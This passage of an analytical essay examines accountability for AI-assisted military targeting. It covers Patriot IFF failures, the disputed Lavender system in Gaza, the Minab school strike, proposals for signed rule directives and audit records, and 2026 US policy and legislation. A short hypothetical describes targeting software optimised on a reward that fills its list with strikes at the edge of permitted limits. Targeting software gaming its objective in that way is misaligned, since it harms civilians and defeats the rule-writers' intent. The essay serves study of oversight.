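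| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded one of the sets of codes that coalition aircraft used | The battery and its headquarters |
| Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about | Engineers and the manufacturer |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not taken the Patriots' positions into account | Airspace planners |
| Instructions to aircrew | Misleading about flying without IFF | The staff who wrote them |

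Most of these factors came from people who wrote rules, criteria or procedures. None was a misjudgment by the soldiers, who had complied with their rules of engagement. The Board did find that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The rules allowed the crew to wait, but training can remove that kind of discretion. Theirs had taught them to fire, and they thought a missile was about to hit them.

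The British inquiry could not easily reach the people responsible for the criteria. Ivor Caplin, a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The published summary names no individual. It lists eight recommendations, five from the Board and three from the senior officer who reviewed its work, and most concern British aircraft and coordination between commands. On the Patriot itself, the Board recommended sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what the US did.

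### Foresight and many hands

Whoever wrote the Patriot's criteria could have predicted that a friendly aircraft without a working IFF might resemble a missile. The coalition had procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed, so planners knew that it happened. The rule-writers could not have predicted the Tornado's particular fault and its descent towards the battery, and they can object that nobody foresees every case. But Blycha and colleagues point out that the test in negligence law is whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Negligence law deals with compensation, however, and criminal courts require more.

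Some failures come from what a rule leaves out. Blycha and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system given an objective may push anything the objective omits to an extreme. Suppose headquarters rewards targeting software for the number of strikes it can clear under the depot rules. Its list could fill with buildings where the oldest source is 47 hours old and staff expect exactly five deaths. Each recommendation would comply with the rules, although whoever wrote them never meant the limits to become the norm.

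Rule-writers can be expected to find out how their rules work in practice and to fix them, though nobody can reasonably demand perfect foresight. An author may have an excuse the first time a rule leads to the wrong building. After the third report of the same failure, the author knows about the problem and is making a new decision by leaving the rule in place.

The other difficulty is that so many people contribute. A working IFF would have prevented the shootdown, and tighter criteria might have. Everyone involved can truthfully say that someone else could have stopped it. This is a serious obstacle to blaming or convicting any one person, but a much smaller one to accountability in the sense of having to explain one's decisions. An inquiry can ask whoever wrote the criteria about the criteria, and the airspace planner about the routes, without first deciding how responsible each was for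 the deaths.

Holding people accountable for the rules they write and encode requires knowing who they are. Under Australian defence policy, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, each function that uses AI must have an identifiable "Accountable Officer", and staff must document every transfer of that role. Investigators can therefore start with that officer. But an officer who answers for a whole function may never have seen the threshold that caused a death, so the record should also name whoever set each threshold.

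### Lavender

The best-known dispute about thresholds concerns Lavender, software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The IDF (2024) rejects the article's central claims as "completely false" in a statement that it updated in October 2026.

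| | The officers' account | The Israeli military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A model that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant | A database that cross-references existing intelligence for analysts |
| What it meant to be marked | For suspected junior militants, staff had to treat it much like an order | It can never be the only basis for identifying someone as a target |
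| Human check | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | An analyst examines the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer approves; a commander then decides whether to strike |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed limit, at one stage 15 or 20 for each junior suspect | An individual assessment for every strike, never by category |

Some independent evidence supports the officers' account of the scores. Three people familiar with the systems also told the Washington Post that Lavender scored individuals, according to the Jerusalem Post. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement to the Guardian that it uses no AI system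 that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

The evidence on the human checks is weaker. The officers are anonymous, and each saw only part of the process. One of them, whom Abraham calls B., said that after the 20-second check, permission to bomb was still subject to an examination of the expected civilian harm. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully test the reports without access to the systems, which the military has not given. The officers' and the military's accounts may also be partly compatible, since much of the military's statement describes required procedures, while the officers describe what they say people did in the first weeks of a war.

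Who is responsible depends on which account is right. If the military is right about its procedures and an analyst spent only 20 seconds on a target, that analyst broke a binding rule. If the officers are right, their superiors had told them to work this way, and whoever gave that permission is mainly responsible. The superiors would have questions to answer in either case, because B. described doing dozens of these checks a day, and a supervisor could have spotted that from the number of approvals alone.

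Abraham's figures show how much the people who set the policy decided. At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. Checking each one for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, and checking each for half an hour would take 18,500. Whoever demanded targets on that scale without adding staff also decided that the checks would be shallow. According to the officers, the army approved general use of the list after checking a random sample of several hundred people and finding Lavender about 90% accurate. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would be mistakes. The people who commissioned the sample could work out that total, which was not visible to an analyst looking at one name.

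The 90% figure also holds only for the threshold at which the army took the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them. In an invented example, 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them are mistakes. If a lower threshold adds 17,000 people and 40% of those are mistakes, the number of mistakes rises from 2,000 to 8,800, or almost a quarter of the list. Anyone who lowers a threshold should expect both the number and the share of mistakes to rise. Sylvia (2025) warns that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

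Critics have focused on the design and the policy more than on individual analysts. In a September 2026 interview titled *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender in breach of humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". By the officers' account, a few decisions about thresholds and casualty limits largely determined which strikes went ahead, and the thousands of approvals added little.

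People at lower levels made some of those decisions. One source told Abraham of adding about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. The source later considered this a serious decision and said such decisions "were not made at high levels". Permission to change a list or a setting is enough to make a fairly junior officer a rule-writer.

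### Orders that an operator must refuse

However much the rule-writers decide, an operator may not carry out an order that is plainly criminal. The statute of the International Criminal Court accepts superior orders as a defence only if the accused had a legal duty to obey, the accused did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Israeli law has a famous version of the test for manifest unlawfulness, from a case in which border police killed dozens of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956. The villagers were coming home after the start of a curfew they had not heard about. The military court that convicted some of the men said that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order.

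This is a sound objection to moving *all* the responsibility to rule-writers, but it covers only a small part of what can go wrong. An order is manifestly unlawful when its illegality is obvious from what it tells people to do, such as shooting prisoners. "Strike D-17, an ammunition depot" looks lawful even if the depot is a shelter, and a threshold set at 0.6 instead of 0.8 gives the officer no visible sign of a problem. For faults like these, the officer has a duty to verify what they feasibly can, and most of the remaining responsibility falls to the people who could see the error rates.

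Casualty limits are a harder case. One of Abraham's sources, A., said superiors told staff they could kill suspected junior militants along with many civilians, and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". If that is accurate, A. understood what the policy did, and officers in that position would struggle to claim they saw nothing wrong. A lawyer might answer that a limit only sets a maximum and that a commander could still weigh each strike. The officers claim that nobody weighed each strike, but the military denies this.

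Citing rules could help here. The message "civilian harm: within limits" leaves out the fact that the limit is 20. If an officer instead reads "Rule 9 permits up to 20 civilian deaths for any suspected member", they can object to that limit, and can no longer excuse a failure to object by saying they didn't know it.

The operator's duty to refuse does not make the rule-writer accountable. After Kafr Qasim, several of the policemen went to prison, at least for a time. A separate court tried the brigade commander who had set the curfew and fined him one small coin.

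### Signing for the rules in advance

Two proposals would establish who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Both come from work on autonomous systems, but the problem is similar when a person has only seconds to approve a recommendation.

Devitt models the advance control directive on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. It would cover systems that act too fast for people to follow or out of contact with them. A commander, lawyers, engineers and operational experts would work through scenarios in simulation, slowing down the fast ones. They would then write down what the system may do, the conditions it needs, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records it must keep. The directive would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the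 commander authorised.

An entry for D-17 might record that Colonel Haas set the 48-hour limit for fixed depots in this district, valid until 30 June, because four of 200 surveyed sites had changed use within two days. Another might record that the vendor answers for the image model's stated error rate of 5% in daylight. An investigator would then know whom to ask and what evidence they had. If the strike took place at night, the investigator could also see that nobody had vouched for the model's accuracy at night.

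Devitt adds that a directive is only as good as the information behind it. A commander who receives partial information has not really made the decision, so a vendor that hides bad test results should bear more of the responsibility for what follows. Devitt also acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because circumstances near the end of life change quickly and in ways patients did not imagine. Circumstances in war change in the same way, so directives look more promising for narrow functions, such as finding trapped miners, than for choosing targets in a city.

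Blycha and colleagues published the other proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in November 2026. It would pair paragraphs of a military order with clauses a computer can run. A legal officer would review the clauses, and the commander's approval would work as a signature on a particular version. Before the system acts, separate software would test the proposed action against the clauses and allow it, deny it or send it to a named officer. A commander and a legal officer would both have to approve some kinds of attack. The record would show which version of the rules applied and who had signed it.

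This would solve the problem of the unknown author. If Rule 3 turned out to be wrong, an inquiry would need only minutes to find the officer who approved it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the results can be only as good as the drafting, that people must still judge distinction and proportionality, and that the system records an approval given without thought but cannot prevent it. There is no evidence yet from targeting. Their military example is an imaginary rescue drone, and they have yet to report results from their simulations.

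In a targeting cell, a legal officer who cannot read code will review the English text of Rule 3 and may sign a clause whose code does something else. The officer should therefore also sign test cases, such as "a call from 59 hours ago and an image from yesterday: not permitted". The second signature, like the second approver proposed on The Cove, adds less protection if the signer relies on the first person's review. Suppose the commander and the legal officer each miss 20% of faulty clauses. If they work independently, about 4% get past both, but if the legal officer relies on the commander's summary, the figure could be close to 20%.

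The most worrying feature of the design is how it would learn. If the responsible person keeps approving the same kind of action, the software can propose a new clause that allows it without further approval, and the person has to approve that clause only once. Abraham's sources say staff did something similar with Lavender, cutting their checks to a few seconds after it seemed to be right most of the time. Under this design, a habit of careless approval could become a formally approved rule.

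Another risk is that Elish's moral crumple zone moves up the hierarchy. An officer who has to sign 300 clauses the evening before an operation will be easy to identify but will not have read them. Whoever set that deadline should have to answer for it too.

### When a change needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It is not settled whether decision support software counts as any of these. Software that plans fuel deliveries presumably does not, but the case is much stronger for software that identifies targets and matches weapons with them, because it helps determine whom an attack hits.

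If the software does count, the next question is whether an update requires a new review. Blycha and colleagues argue that retraining a model, or letting it learn in the field, should trigger one, because the system in use is no longer the one that lawyers examined. This seems right in principle, but a vendor may release a new version every two weeks, and no legal office could conduct 26 full reviews a year for every product.

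A quicker approach would be to review only the cases in which an update changes the software's verdict. Suppose staff keep 1,000 past cases with known answers. The old and new versions each get 50 wrong, but 30 of the new version's mistakes are ones the old version did not make. Officers who had learned where the old version fails would now expect mistakes in some of the wrong kinds of case. A lawyer and an analyst could examine the 60 changed verdicts, 30 for the worse and 30 for the better, in five hours at five minutes each. They could order a full review if the new mistakes had something in common, such as involving schools.

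Article 36 review is poorly suited to changes in the rules themselves. In the Australian system that Devitt describes, the review takes place in the second of five stages, along with testing and certification. Rules of engagement, operating parameters and targeting directives come in the fifth, when commanders decide to use the system. The lawyers who reviewed the weapon therefore cannot have seen the rules it would apply. If a headquarters raises a casualty limit from five to 20, or lowers a threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the software stays the same and the vendor has nothing to report. Either change could lead to more civilian deaths than a faulty update. Someone with legal training should have to approve any such change before it takes effect, whether or not it counts as a new weapon.

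## Who can inspect the record afterwards

Even if a brigade kept a complete record of the strike on D-17, including who chose the 48-hour limit, the record would do little for accountability unless someone who can impose consequences was entitled to see it.

### What a usable record holds

An inquiry can use only what somebody saved at the time. For D-17, that would have to include:

| What the record holds | Example for D-17 | Question it helps to answer |
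|---|---|---|
| The recommendation, exactly as the screen showed it | "The rules permit a strike", with all the supporting text | What did the officer and the commander have in front of them? |
| The rules and their versions | Rule 3, its code, and who signed it | Did the software apply the orders then in force, and who wrote them? |
| The facts, with sources and dates | Call of 12 May, 21:15; drone image of 13 May, 06:40 | Were the facts true and recent? |
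| Model versions and settings | Version of the image model; threshold of 0.8 | Would another version or setting have changed the answer? |
| Time and actions during review | Image open for 50 seconds; transcript never opened | Did anyone check? |
| Approvals | Operations officer 09:04, brigade commander 09:11 | Who decided, and with what authority? |
| Dissent and overrides | Analyst's note that the call may concern another depot | Did anyone object, and who set the objection aside? |

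The software has to save what the screen showed because databases change. If somebody corrects the entry for D-17 the day after the strike, an investigator who opens the database will see it listed as a shelter and wonder how anyone missed that.

An inquiry may also learn little from rerunning the software. Unlike a rule engine, a language model may give a different answer to the same inputs the second time, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that the headquarters used. Maven has also relied on more than one company's models. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven workflows for firing over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. With only the entry "recommended by Maven", an inquiry would have to guess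 which model was involved.

A review time records only how long the image was open, so fifty seconds doesn't prove that the officer looked at it, though two seconds is good evidence that the officer did not study it. The brigade should also keep the recommendations it refused, because otherwise nobody can work out how often its officers caught a mistake.

Dissent is the easiest part of the record to lose, since people often voice it in a corridor or on the phone. According to reporting that Just Security cites, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If so, investigators need to know who gave the warnings and what answer they got, but people involved in a disaster tend to remember such conversations differently from one another.

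### Four kinds of inspector

The unit that used the software can inspect the record first and see the most of it. Its staff know the district and can fix a broken rule the same afternoon, but they can't read every record from a large campaign. Just Security, citing Airwars, reports that the United States and Israel struck 17,000 targets in Iran over 40 days. Reviewing one record per target, at an hour each, would take 17,000 hours.

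Reviewing a random sample of 300 records would take 300 hours. If the staff found no serious fault in any of them, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records contained a fault of the kind a record can reveal. There could still be up to 170 bad strikes. The unit would also be judging its own work, and people used to twenty-second checks may see nothing odd about them.

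Military investigators and courts come from outside the unit and can question witnesses under oath. They need the parts of the record that bear on state of mind, such as evidence that nobody opened a transcript. They can still use classified records. In a US court-martial, for example, the judge can accept an edited summary of secret evidence or close the courtroom. But a senior commander often appoints the investigator, sets the questions and receives the report. An investigator in that position will find it easier to ask why nobody acted on an analyst's note than to ask who at headquarters decided how fast the target list had to grow.

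A legislature can ask about policy as well as single strikes. It could demand to know how many recommendations officers refused last year, or who approved a lower threshold, and it can change the law or withhold money if it dislikes the answers. But it depends on the armed forces for those answers. In March, House Democrats wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams. Members of the minority party usually can't issue subpoenas on their own, so they have little power to compel an answer.

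The public and the victims see the least of the record. A family in Minab needs to know who fired the missile, why, and whether anyone will make amends, not the threshold of an image model. American law gives the family almost no way to force an answer, because the main statute that lets people sue the government for injuries excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat.

Much of what the public knows about Maven has come from lawsuits and journalism. A declaration about Grok was part of a lawsuit against xAI. In a March 2026 book, the journalist Katrina Manson revealed that the military had used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the leader of Islamic State.

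### What official texts require

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, one of them called "traceable". NATO's members agreed on a principle of "explainability and traceability" in 2021, and Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) followed in March, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June. The Australian department summarises its policy on a web page titled *Artificial intelligence*.

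| Text | Covers decision support? | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles (2020) | Yes | Department policy | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only functions within weapon systems | Binds the department, which can revise it | Controls "readily understandable to trained operators" |
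| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | Political commitment | AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent" |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Binds the ministry | Systems and outputs "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" |
| Australian policy (March 2026) | Yes | Department policy | "individual accountability for AI-enabled decisions and outcomes" |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Yes | Binds US agencies until a president changes it | AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" |

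None of the quoted passages requires a record like the one for D-17. The American "traceable" principle comes closest, but it is about how engineers built the system. A headquarters could have flawless design documents and no note of whether anyone opened the transcript. The words "appropriately" and "relevant" also leave the armed forces a lot of discretion, including over who counts as a relevant individual. None of the quoted passages gives that status to a legislator, a judge or a bereaved parent.

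The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 leaves a bigger gap. It covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", which excludes planning software that only proposes targets. CSIS argues for treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would help close the gap.

NSPM-11 covers decision support, but its list of required qualities includes neither traceability nor explainability. The nearest item is controllability, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Staff can monitor and correct a system without knowing why it made a recommendation. The memorandum doesn't mention the 2020 principles, but it orders agencies to align their AI policies with its own.

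The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The memorandum's paragraph on accountability is mostly about Americans' free speech, privacy and civil liberties, so it offers little to anyone asking about a strike abroad. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, and part of the policy will be in a classified annex.

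One clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. If agencies enforce this, somebody in government should know when each model changed, which could help investigators.

The update to Directive 3000.09 that the memorandum ordered was due by 3 September. In July it was still pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The executive branch can change the directive again after any update, and an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that it can have such directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without asking Congress.

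### The September hearing and the defence bill

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI that included decision support. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, none of whom represented the Pentagon. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission can draw attention to a problem, but it can't pass or amend bills.

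No law had followed by 8 December. The most relevant proposals, which Just Security compares, are bills on military AI that several senators introduced in May and June, before the hearing. Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records relating to targeting decisions. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI, and Adam Schiff's would name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. But the bills give little guidance on what a record must contain, so an officer could comply with a duty to keep "records" by saving only the approval.

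Some of these ideas went into the summer versions of the annual defence bill. The House version would have extended Directive 3000.09 to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, and required it to be auditable and traceable. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said that people with different expertise check one another in conventional planning, while the reasoning of an AI system is almost impossible to follow. Bill Bender, a retired general, also supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

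The Senate version would have created a repository of failures involving autonomous weapons and military AI. The Minab case might never have been recorded there, because an official could have classified the false database entry as a human error. Just Security notes that few of the Senate bills specifically require anyone to report civilian harm or overreliance.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the defence bill. The House released its own version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Both chambers had to pass the same text before it could go to the president. The Senate committee did not mention the AI provisions in its announcement.

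### Secrecy on top of opacity

Someone who can see a record may still not understand it. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this problem the "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name. AI systems are hard to understand, and national security agencies classify how they use them. Each obstacle makes the other worse. A senator with a security clearance might open the log for a strike and find only "confidence 0.94", and the engineer who could explain the number might not be cleared to know what the military used it for.

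Justifications that cite rules would reduce the opacity, since people can understand a justification such as "one source, two required" without an engineer's help. They would do much less about the secrecy, because a justification that quotes classified rules of engagement would probably be classified too.

People with clearances could inspect the record on the public's behalf, as committee staff, inspectors general and judges already do for other secrets. This is reasonable as long as the public can find out that they inspected it, what they concluded and what happened next.

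Armed forces can also publish a redacted report. The US military released one on the Kunduz hospital attack in April 2016, less than seven months after the attack. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the military withheld its report because of classification, as Just Security notes, and The New York Times had to sue to get redacted parts. Both investigations dealt with secret intelligence, so secrecy alone is unlikely to explain why the military released one report and withheld the other.

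### Explanations that help the enemy

An adversary who learns how a system works can predict its output. Someone who knew the depot rules could move shells every day, so that two recent sources never pointed to the same building. Worse, someone who knew that intercepted calls count as sources could stage a call about ammunition at an address where families were sheltering, and film any strike that followed. Armed forces therefore have good reason to hide rules, thresholds and model details that are still in use.

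The case for secrecy is weaker after a strike has happened. A headquarters can change the 48-hour limit before it publishes anything. The facts that matter most to an inquiry may also reveal nothing about how a model works. For example, knowing that planners used a seven-year-old picture would not help anyone fool an image classifier.

Different inspectors can be given different levels of access. The unit needs the thresholds, a court may need the whole log in a closed session, and the families need the finding about what went wrong. Too much secrecy is also a security risk, because if few friendly reviewers can look for flaws, one may survive until the enemy finds it by trial and error.

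### Records written to satisfy an audit

People who expect their records to be inspected write them to satisfy the inspector. Suppose headquarters orders officers to spend at least 30 seconds on each recommendation, and the software unlocks the approval button after 30 seconds. The log may then show 400 approvals at 31 seconds each. Every entry complies with the order, but together they suggest that officers were waiting for the button to unlock. An auditor who checked entries one at a time would miss this, so auditors should look at the distribution of approval times across the whole log. Records that the software makes automatically, such as which images an officer opened, are harder to fake than assurances the officer types.

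A detailed log can discourage dissent. An analyst may not record a doubt that could embarrass a superior, and an officer who reads a recorded doubt becomes easier to blame. The US Air Force has faced a similar problem with plane crashes and often runs two inquiries. Witnesses in the safety inquiry can speak under a promise of confidentiality, while a separate legal inquiry gathers evidence for public release. Holding two inquiries might also work for targeting errors, though victims' families would have reason to object if the truth came out only in the confidential one.

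### The withheld Minab inquiry

The military seems to have quickly worked out much of what happened in the Minab strike, but the public learned all of this from leaks. Reuters reported on 5 March, within a week of the strike, that an initial internal investigation had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Within another week, people briefed on the preliminary findings had described how the old database entry led to the strike.

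In May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week and for a plan to prevent a repeat. They wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting". A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing.

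The reported plan to wait until after the midterm elections to release the conclusions had nothing to do with the quality of the evidence, though investigators can have good reasons for delay, such as protecting a possible prosecution. A more detailed log would have helped the investigators but would not have made anyone release their conclusions.

The secrecy also leaves the most serious accusation, the UN mission's finding of recklessness, unresolved. That finding depends on what people knew at the time, so a record of who saw which warning could support or undermine it. While the Pentagon withholds that record, the families can't use it, and neither can an officer who raised the alarm and wants to prove it.

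Public accountability would have required a duty to publish an unclassified account by a fixed date, and someone outside the chain of command with the power to enforce that duty. Just Security points out that the Senate bills do not deal with investigations after a strike. Representative Yassamin Ansari proposed a narrower duty in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Pentagon would have to report to Congress on its use of AI in the Iran strikes, starting with those of 28 February, within 60 days of the defence bill becoming law.
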